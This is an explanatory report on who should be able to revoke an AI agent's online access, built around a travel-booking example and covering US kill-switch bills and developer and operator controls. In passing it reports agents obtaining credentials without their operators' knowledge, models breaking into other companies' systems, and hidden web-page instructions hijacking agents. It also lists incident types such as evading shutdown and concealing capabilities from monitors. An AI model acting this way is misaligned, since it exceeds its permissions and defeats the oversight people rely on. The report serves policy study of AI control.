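# Who should hold authority to revoke an AI agent's ability to act online

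## What an agent needs in order to act online, and who can take it away

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. A chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon returns text, while an agent given the same request can search the airlines' sites, log in, pay and send back a ticket.

Much of an agent's work happens on computers and accounts that belong to other people, where it can go wrong. An agent may spend money nobody approved, or follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points out that agents have also acquired and used accounts and credentials without the knowledge of their operators (the people or organisations that run them). Someone then has to end the agent's permission to act (revocation), and people disagree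 about who that should be. A government could order it, or the decision could rest with the developer (the company that trained the model), the operator, the bodies that issue digital credentials, or each website and user separately. Most of these parties already control something the agent cannot work without.

Travel booking shows how control over an agent is divided. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses a holiday booking to explain what an agent is. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that Booking.com now has an agent that can book trips, restaurants and concert tickets. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel, for at most $1,200. A small travel company operates the agent, pays a developer for the use of a model and rents computers from a host. The agent reads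 the customer's calendar, compares flights, proposes an itinerary, pays and collects the ticket.

### Five things the travel agent depends on

In November 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a vocabulary for cutting off AI systems. It places kill switches, meaning prepared ways to stop an AI system quickly, at many "intervention levels", from chips and buildings to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown there and need not be the company that developed or owns the technology. At each level, some actions are narrowly targeted and others are broad, and broader actions disrupt bystanders more. The travel agent has five such dependencies, and a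 different party can cut each of them.

An agent consults a model at every step. The agent's program sends the model the state of the task and gets back the next action, such as opening a page or filling in a date, so if the model stops responding, the agent stops too. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access to it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill still in committee in September, lists stopping the model, ending users' access and suspending a single account as separate capabilities. Closing a travel company's account would cut off all of that company's customers, while stopping the model would cut off everyone who uses it. Earlier in 2026, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its most capable models, and the order, since reversed, also affected people at allied institutions,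 according to Lawfare. Developers can't cut off copies of a model that run on other people's machines, which is why Colgan and colleagues expect that a model-level shutdown might fail.

The agent's own program also needs a computer, often not the one that runs the model. The host and the operator who rents the machine are the intervention owners here. Feldgoise and colleagues say intervention at this level can range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a data center, which would cut off every business that rents space in it. Disconnecting equipment on a small scale is easy. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), though Vermeer thought doing the same on a global scale close to impossible. Cutting grid power may not stop the agent, because on-site backup kept data centers running in two recent events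 that Colgan and colleagues describe. They add that a shutdown is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it. Stopping the machine also leaves the job unfinished, so the Lisbon customer may have a paid flight and no hotel.

An agent needs credentials to access something that belongs to the customer, such as a calendar, though it may need none to search the open web. South and colleagues see no great difficulty with letting an agent read a calendar, since people already give calendar apps this kind of access. Payment is harder. The customer could type a card number into the agent's instructions, but then the only protection is the model's reliability, and an attacker might manipulate the model. South and colleagues would have the agent authorised at particular booking services, which store the card securely and enforce a spending limit.

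In a live trial in November 2026, an agent from Booked AI searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight without receiving the card number, which stayed in another company's vault, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). The customer approved one booking at one price. Mastercard's system compared the payment with that approval, would have blocked it if the two didn't match, and required a new approval for any further purchase. Permission this narrow leaves little to revoke, since it runs out after one ticket. Mastercard also describes a pilot in Thailand in which an agent booked an airport ride using similar stand-ins for card details.

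The issuer of a credential can withdraw it, and usually the customer who granted it can too. If the payment company withdraws the agent's payment credential, the agent can still compare flights but can't buy one. Other customers are unaffected unless the travel company uses one shared credential for everybody. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey of the field, describes designs in which an intermediary keeps the credentials, checks each request against the customer's grant and performs the operation itself, so the agent never holds a reusable credential that it could lose or hide. Without such an arrangement, people can revoke only the credentials they know about.

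Internet providers control the network connection, as does the host inside a data center. They can block a single IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, or break the connections among many addresses. Blocking even one address may cut off unrelated users, because programs rented from the same host often share an address, and the agent can return online if it gets a new one. Complete disconnection requires reaching many private companies, and Colgan and colleagues warn that one missed path can defeat it.

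Finally, the airline has to let the agent in. On November 11, 2026, United Airlines announced that it was banning AI agents from booking for travelers. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) reports that United cited security risks and a possible breach of federal rules. Vasile's *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (2026) adds data privacy to those reasons. The ban stops the travel agent only at United, but it applies even to agents that have done nothing wrong. It may also cover other software. Schlappig's *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (2026) notes that the wording is broad enough to include award search tools, which look for seats that travelers can buy with miles.

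### How a site recognises an agent

A refusal like United's works only if the site can tell an agent from a person, or one agent from another. Many sites publish a file naming the programs they want to stay away. But programs report their own names, so an agent can get past by giving the name of an ordinary web browser. Tokens and certificates are harder to fake than names.

A token is a string of characters that an issuer gives a program so that the customer doesn't have to share a password. The customer logs in at the calendar provider, sees what access the agent wants and approves it. The provider then sends the agent a token that allows that access for a limited time, and the agent attaches it to every request. OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for this exchange. South and colleagues propose extending it with credentials that identify the agent, the customer behind it and the limits the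 customer set. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, including a thief. How quickly a withdrawal takes effect depends on how the site checks tokens. A site that asks the issuer about the token at each request will reject the agent's next request after a withdrawal. Many sites check only the issuer's digital signature and the expiry date, so they accept a withdrawn token until it expires.

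A certificate is a file that links a name to a public key and carries the signature of the issuer that checked the name. The public key is one of a pair of very large numbers, and the holder keeps the other, the private key, secret. When the travel agent connects, its software uses the private key to sign a fresh piece of data. The site verifies the signature with the public key, then confirms that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts. A thief who copies the certificate can't use it without the private key. Web browsers check sites this way whenever they open a secure page, and when both ends present certificates, the method is called mutual TLS. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, finds mutual TLS insufficient on its own. The certificate may prove that a connection comes from the travel company's server, but it doesn't show which customer sent the agent or how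 much it may spend. An issuer revokes a certificate by announcing that it is no longer valid, which has no effect on sites that don't check for the announcement.

The choice between revoking a token and revoking a certificate also determines who else loses access. Revoking a token can stop one customer's agent at one service. If the travel company has a single certificate for all its agents, revoking it stops every customer's booking at sites that require the certificate.

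### Slowing, pausing and ending an agent's access

Restrictions on an agent range from throttling to full revocation. Throttling limits how fast or how much an agent can do, for example to one search a minute, but leaves its permissions alone. A suspension is a revocation that the party imposing it intends to be temporary and can lift. A full revocation ends the permission, so the agent needs a new grant to return. Operators' tools already support these distinctions. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* (2026) lists brief pauses and hard stops among the options, and says that rapid containment can disrupt agents doing legitimate work. A mistaken throttle delays the Lisbon customer by some minutes, while a mistaken suspension might lose them the fare. After a mistaken full revocation, the customer has to grant every permission again, if the issuer will still deal with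 the travel company.

One party may decide to revoke an agent's permission and another may carry out the decision. The revoking authority is the party whose decision ends the permission. For example, a court might decide that the travel agent must stop buying tickets, and the payment company would then disable the credential. CSET's intervention owners are the people who carry out the revocation. They may be badly placed to decide on it, and Vermeer doubts that companies would use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build, because they would lose business by shutting down their own systems.

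The opposite weakness is an authority that can decide to stop an agent but has no working way to reach whoever owns the mechanism for doing so. Colgan and colleagues think current US proposals have this weakness because they concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an order has to settle before it can work: where the incident comes from, the least disruptive action that would halt it, who owns the mechanism for that action and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify the result. Verification matters because an issuer can obey an order at once while sites still accept the old token. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), a paper on the gateways between agents and their tools, names this gap in its title.

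### Three models of authority

The proposals for who should decide fall into three models, which differ in whose decision binds whom.

In a centralized model, one authority decides and its decision binds everyone concerned. Say a national regulator had this power and found that an AI travel agent was buying tickets with stolen cards. Its order would require the developer, the host, the payment company and every airline under its jurisdiction to cut the agent off, even those that thought the regulator was wrong.

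In a federated model, several authorities each decide for their own members and agree to honour one another's decisions. Here the payment company might revoke the travel agent's credential and notify the other issuers in the agreement, which would withdraw the airline and hotel logins they had given the agent. An issuer outside the agreement could leave its own credential in force.

In a decentralized model, each user and each relying party (a website or service that checks credentials and decides whom to let in) makes its own decision about an agent's access, and that decision binds nobody else. United's ban and a customer's withdrawal of calendar access are both examples. An airline that catches the agent with a stolen card can ban it, but the agent can immediately try another airline.

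Developers and operators do not fit neatly into any of the three categories. A developer that closes the travel company's account binds everyone who depends on that account, much as a central authority would. But it cannot control a rival's model, and the travel company may be able to switch to one the same afternoon. An operator has even less reach, since it can stop only its own agents.

Which model works best depends partly on attribution, meaning whether the revoking authority can find out which agent did the harm and who runs it. An airline that sees a suspicious purchase may not know which company is behind it, and the developer may know the account but never see the purchase. Speed also matters, measured up to when the last site stops accepting the credential, because an agent can buy many tickets in an hour. The power to stop an agent that steals could also be misused to stop a competitor's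 or critic's agent everywhere. Borders limit some authorities more than others. The customer, the travel company, the host and the airline may be in four countries, and a regulator's order may bind only one of them. The choice also depends on what hearing the travel company and its customers should get, and whether it has to come before revocation or can wait until afterwards, when the flight may already have left.

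## The view that government should be able to order a shutdown

In the main American version of the centralized model, a government official could order an AI developer to shut down a system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed this in the AI Kill Switch Act. They introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

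### The case for a government order

Supporters point out that when an agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim usually has no contract with the developer and cannot stop the model. It can only defend its own computers while the agent keeps operating elsewhere. Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization. Models from Anthropic and Meta had by then done so during cybersecurity tests, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

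The developer may have reasons to delay a shutdown. Stopping a model loses business, as Vermeer of RAND pointed out, and draws attention to a failure. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that AI companies had not been "fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The groups were asking for the government to set safety standards, but their complaint also applies to shutdowns, because a company that alone decides when to stop its product also decides how serious its own failure is.

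Supporters add that only a state can force a company to act. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models. Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, says in the same document that the government "must have the power to shut them down when they threaten national security". Leahy sees the bill as one step towards dealing with the larger danger that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have agreed to show new models to US authorities before release, but this commitment is voluntary and doesn't require a kill switch, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

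The sponsors deny that the bill would hold the industry back. Lieu compares it to crash testing for cars and says it leaves companies free to build models as they like. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers from those who can't: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." If Beall is right, companies have a commercial reason to build a shutdown switch even without a law, but not necessarily to use it when that would cost them money. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, though this result doesn't show who voters think should control it.

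Lieu's best evidence is that the government has already used a law meant for something else to shut models down. The June 12 export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month.

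According to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein concluded that the United States has enormous power over the most advanced models but no coherent rules for using it. Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that Congress has to set a proper framework if Washington is going to switch such models on and off. Lieu makes the same point in an opinion article, writing that officials had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world", and adding, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Rozenshtein and Lieu make a more modest argument than Leahy, asking Congress to write rules for a power that the executive branch has already used.

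### Which companies the Act covers and what they must be able to do

The Act, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain a working means of shutdown and would create an emergency power to make them use it. Under the House text, the requirement applies to a company that runs a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices.

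The small travel company in the Lisbon example is far below the revenue line, so the government would have to act through its developer. A large booking platform might itself be covered if it earned $500 million from an assistant built on someone else's model. The Act exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after. In doing so, the Secretary would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, the systems' national-security capabilities and how developers release model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

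Lieu concedes that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run outside the developer's control. This gap is especially serious for agents, because an operator who expects a shutdown order can choose an open-weight model. Lieu's office describes Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as quickly catching up with those of the leading US labs.

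A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, meaning stop the model from producing output;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend access for a particular "account, user, or use pattern";
- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. Its most useful provision for agents covers accounts, users and use patterns, and doesn't require a catastrophic risk. Either the developer or the Secretary can identify an account as posing a risk of violating the law or the developer's terms of service. If the travel company's agent were buying tickets with stolen cards, the developer would need to be able to suspend that account without affecting its other customers. A "use pattern" could cover several accounts, so a developer might suspend every account whose agent was testing stolen card numbers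 in the same way, before it knew who any of the operators were. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* interprets the duty as covering models "including any AI agents", and the bill's definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI.

However, the bill requires only that the developer be able to suspend the account. The Secretary may order a suspension only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, and ordinary card fraud may well not qualify. On a plain reading, the developer could decline to act if the Secretary flagged the travel company's account.

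The bill also describes milder measures, including slowing the model's output, limiting users' access or the system's computing power, disabling a single capability, and moving operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. These would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident, and would vary with how severe and immediate the risk was. The bill would only require the Secretary to consider mandating such a graduated framework when writing the rules, although Lieu's office says the Act would "establish" one.

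### When the Secretary could issue an order

Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a covered system down;
- conduct by the system that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
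- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, altering its safety restrictions without authorization, subverting a shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

The government could not order a shutdown until one of these incidents had happened. Under the Act's text, a credible risk triggers only the graduated measures that the Secretary might require, although Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Act as letting the government step in when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The difference may matter less than it seems, because concealment and loss of control count as incidents even if nobody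 is hurt.

Loss of control is a very broad category if read literally. If a malicious web page tricks the travel agent into booking a hotel in Porto that nobody asked for, the agent is pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The bill's examples suggest that its drafters had more serious cases in mind, but the examples follow the word "including", so they don't limit the definition. It is harder to classify an agent that obeys a criminal operator's instruction to use stolen cards. The operator intends the result and the developer doesn't, and the phrase "developer or operator" leaves it unclear whose intention counts.

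The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing, so it is doubtful whether the Act would have applied to the case that prompted it. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the Hugging Face intrusion, yet OpenAI said the incident occurred "during an internal evaluation", Roll Call reports. The sponsors could reply that a model inside another company's systems has left the controlled environment, so the red-teaming exclusion no longer protects its developer. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing an order would have good reason to argue that its test was still under way. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion once a test affects outsiders.

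### How an order would work

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of those two could veto it. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and it could require any of the four actions that the company must be able to take. The company could appeal but would have to comply in the meantime.

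As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did) for investigators. It would also have to tell operators and users, as far as it can, about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried the order out. The Secretary would then have to verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review, and report to Congress on the incident and each action ordered. Feldgoise and colleagues include verification among the things any shutdown order has to settle, and the Act covers it quite thoroughly, at least for the developer's own systems.

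A company that violates the Act could pay up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. In both cases, the Secretary must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company right at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the higher fine would be nearly 15 times that amount. A company with tens of billions in annual revenue would worry about it much less. The Secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to compel compliance.

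None of this helps if the Secretary doesn't know about the incident. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but an agent can do its damage in an afternoon. The Secretary can subpoena documents and testimony and open an investigation, but needs some reason to start. So the government would depend for early warning partly on the same companies that the Act's supporters don't trust to act promptly. A much shorter deadline for ongoing incidents would fit their argument better.

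### Who would decide under the other proposals

The other American proposals give the decision to someone else or change when it is made. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The switch is meant for a model that humans can no longer control, perhaps because it has been improving itself. Kennedy's proposal would address Steinhauser's complaint that no law requires a working switch, but companies could still delay using it.

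On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance this bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused, saying another study could mean more delay. On September 15, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that, according to senators, neither this bill, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, nor Senator Josh Hawley's safety bill was moving.

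Three more recent bills would give the Commerce Department power over AI models, mainly before their release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations.

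The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary would also gain the power to issue emergency halting orders, which is the closest equivalent to what Lieu and Moran propose. That power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability addresses the complaint about harm to outsiders by making the developer pay afterwards, and it gives the developer a financial reason to stop a misbehaving agent early.

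Under these three bills, the government would act mostly on what testing reveals about a model. Problems with agents often start after testing, when an operator gives an acceptable model the wrong permissions or a stranger feeds it instructions. Blocking a model's release doesn't address these problems, and Hashim and colleagues mention no power over individual accounts in any of the three bills. On this point, the AI Kill Switch Act suits agents better than the stronger bills do.

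Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it on October 16. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Leaving the decision in effect to a judge would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the court would need evidence of the danger before anyone could act on it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and suggests that it would make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Anthropic has said that it will rewrite the part that overrides some state laws.

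California is also considering an emergency shutoff, under an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom issued on September 18. Recommendations are due in November. The proposals under consideration include requiring companies to develop a shutoff for their most advanced models and placing independent third parties inside those companies to check their safety claims, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The announcement names four expert advisers but no official who could order a company to use the shutoff. The executive order requests advice on the subject, and a binding duty on companies would have to come later.

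None of the federal proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act was not among the eleven. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It has one Republican backer, Maloy. FRONTIER formally has none, since Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original version, has not signed on to the new one. Lieu wanted the Kill Switch Act passed in 2026. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

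State law has been another point of dispute. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). All three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place. If one of them passed and California also acted, a developer could face shutdown duties from two governments.

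### Who pulls the switch, what it shuts off and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it "dangerously unclear" who would activate them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They are criticizing kill-switch proposals in general. The AI Kill Switch Act is more specific than most, but it has a weakness on each of these three questions.

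The Act would leave the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who serves the president and would need no judge's approval. The June order gave critics some reason to worry about favouritism. According to Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth also celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The sponsors can answer that their Act would require a finding that an incident had occurred and a report to Congress, and would allow for court review. That answer is good but incomplete, because the Act doesn't restrict export-control law. An administration that couldn't meet the new conditions could fall back on the old power. Lieu's complaint about a blunt trade instrument would be more convincing if the bill limited that instrument's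 use.

The effect of the switch depends on which of the four actions the Secretary chooses. Stopping a widely used model could halt even the medical tools that Paul worries about. Lieu describes a full shutdown as a last resort. The Act's proportionality requirement supports this, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to try suspending an account first, or to explain why that wouldn't be enough. Such a duty would be a small burden on the government in an emergency, since the explanation need only be a few lines long.

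An order under the Act would also leave much of an agent's access in place, because it binds only the covered company. The travel agent's payment credential and airline login would stay valid after the developer closed the account, and the operator could use them with a rival's model.

The hardest of the three questions is when a shutdown is justified. The sponsors could defend a loose definition of loss of control by arguing that nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might go wrong. This seems reasonable for suspending a single account, because a mistake does little harm and the developer can restore access within hours. It is much less reasonable for stopping a model that millions of people depend on. The Act uses the same list of incidents for both and leaves the Secretary to judge which response is proportionate. The annual updates wouldn't help, because they cover which companies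 and systems fall under the Act, not what counts as an incident. A better bill would let the Secretary suspend accounts on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before stopping a model.

Other critics think the switch itself is dangerous. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. A commentary in CyberScoop compares the Act to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorized parties exploit that access. The commentary admits that the analogy has limits, since Clipper exposed private messages. The Act also differs from Clipper in that it leaves the controls with the company and gives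 the government no direct connection to them. Developers that offer a model through accounts can generally close those accounts already. Still, an intruder who gained access to a developer's shutdown controls could cut off all its customers at once, so the rules would need to specify how companies must protect those controls.

If the company keeps the controls, the government can't stop anything itself. Even if the Act passes, DW points out, it will still rely on the cooperation of private companies that want to make a profit. The fines are meant to secure that cooperation. But under the bill, a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This 30-day allowance has no exception for a defect discovered when the Secretary orders a shutdown and the switch fails.

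## The view that the developer and the operator should decide

The developer's employees would carry out a shutdown order even under the AI Kill Switch Act. The case for company control is that they and the operator's staff shouldn't have to wait for an order, because they can usually find out first what went wrong and stop it with the least harm to others. Senator Kennedy's bill follows this approach, requiring a switch but leaving its use to the companies. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name on September 24 (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*).

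Together, the developer and the operator hold most of the evidence. The developer's servers receive every request that the travel agent sends to the model and produce every reply. The operator knows which customer the agent was working for, what that customer approved and which purchases went through. If an airline reports a stolen card, the travel company can look up the booking and find the task that led to it. A regulator would have to subpoena the same records.

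They also have a contractual right to act. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for businesses that build on its Claude models, let the company suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users has broken the law or the usage policy. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing, though not necessarily in advance, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. This standard is much easier to meet than the Act's, and card fraud would be reason enough to suspend the travel company's account.

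Developers already revoke access on a scale that no court or agency could match. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The January edition gave 1.45 million for the previous six months. Revocation has become routine, but Anthropic doesn't separate accounts that ran agents from those of people chatting with Claude, so the figures don't show how often a ban stops an agent.

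### How a developer cuts off an agent

The travel agent's program attaches an API key to each request it sends to the model. The key is a secret string that identifies the travel company's account, and the developer's servers check it before they run anything.

The narrowest step is to disable that key. The servers then reject the agent's next request, while anything the travel company runs on a different key keeps working. This is the right response to a stolen key, but it does little against a dishonest operator, who can create a new key in a minute.

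Suspending the account disables all its keys and prevents the operator from making more, so every customer's booking stops. The operator may open another account under a different name, so the developer also has to watch for the same payment details or pattern of requests.

The developer can also refuse to run the model. It can filter out certain requests from any account, such as those that look like attempts to test stolen card numbers, or it can withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June after the export-control order.

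Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other developers' models to their own cloud customers and manage those customers' accounts. A developer that wants to stop one of these customers from using its model may have to ask the cloud company to do it.

These steps are only as precise as the developer's judgement about whom to stop. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off all of Belo, a company with more than 60 accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Anthropic's email cited a breach of the usage policy without giving details, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Anthropic had corrected the mistake on its own or because Belo's chief executive had complained publicly.

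Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. This doesn't give an error rate for all 11.4 million bans, because most banned users never appealed. Some may have been fraudsters with no case to make, and others may have given up. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, individual-plan users banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data, so a ban need not destroy their work.

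### How an operator cuts off its own agent

An operator can stop one agent without changing its own account with the developer. An administrator would usually start by disabling the agent's identity at the operator's identity provider, the service that checks logins and issues tokens for the company's software. The provider then stops issuing tokens to the agent and cancels the long-lived ones that the agent uses to renew its access. Some sites will accept an old token until it expires, so the travel company should also contact the payment company and the airlines directly.

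The operator can also block the agent at a gateway, a server that relays requests from the operator's agents to models and tools. One rule there rejects every request the agent sends through it, whichever developer's model the agent uses. The rule fails if the agent can reach the internet another way.

Finally, the operator can stop the running program. Hosting software often restarts a program that stops, so the administrator has to turn off the automatic restart. The administrator also has to find any other agents that this one launched. Stopping the program without withdrawing the tokens is risky, because a copy elsewhere could still use them.

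The operator is also best placed to finish or undo the agent's work afterwards. The travel company can book the Lisbon hotel by hand or cancel the flight. The developer can't do either because it has no dealings with the customer.

These controls work well only if the agent has an identity of its own, and many agents don't. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, or give them long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them. If an employee of the travel company lends the agent a personal login, the logs will show the employee making the purchases, and disabling the login will lock the employee out too. Agents that run on employees' own computers are also hard to track centrally. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

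Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, says agents are loose on networks where "nobody can see them or verify who built them". McEachran reports that the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling agents. Good standards would make operators' switches more reliable, whoever makes the final decision to use them.

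### Microsoft's two proposals

Microsoft has proposed rules for how its models should respond to a shutdown, and its chief executive has separately argued for controls that would work even if a model didn't cooperate.

The rules are in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which Microsoft published on September 14, 2026, for the models it builds itself. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that these models may not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. If a model delegates work to other agents, those agents must also honour shutdown instructions. If the travel agent gave the hotel search to a second agent, an order to stop should reach both. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026) adds that a model must treat any breach of the code as a failure, a rule meant to keep it from going to dangerous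 lengths to finish a task. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to use the revised code in developing its models from 2027.

These provisions cover what a model should do when someone stops it, but not when Microsoft has to stop one. They also depend on training, and a company can't be sure that a model will behave in an emergency as it did in tests.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, addressed that second problem in an article on X on October 10. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that engineers can trace what traditional software does to a particular piece of code, but can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights. He concluded that companies should assume any advanced model might be compromised, and treat it like a powerful employee who could make a mistake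 or fall under an attacker's control. In his view, they should limit its privileges, log what it does and keep the controls outside the model. An authorised person should always be able to pause it or shut it down mid-task.

Nadella also calls for tamper-proof records of every meaningful action. If an operator halted the travel agent after it booked the flight but before it booked the hotel, the operator could use these records to see which steps to finish or undo.

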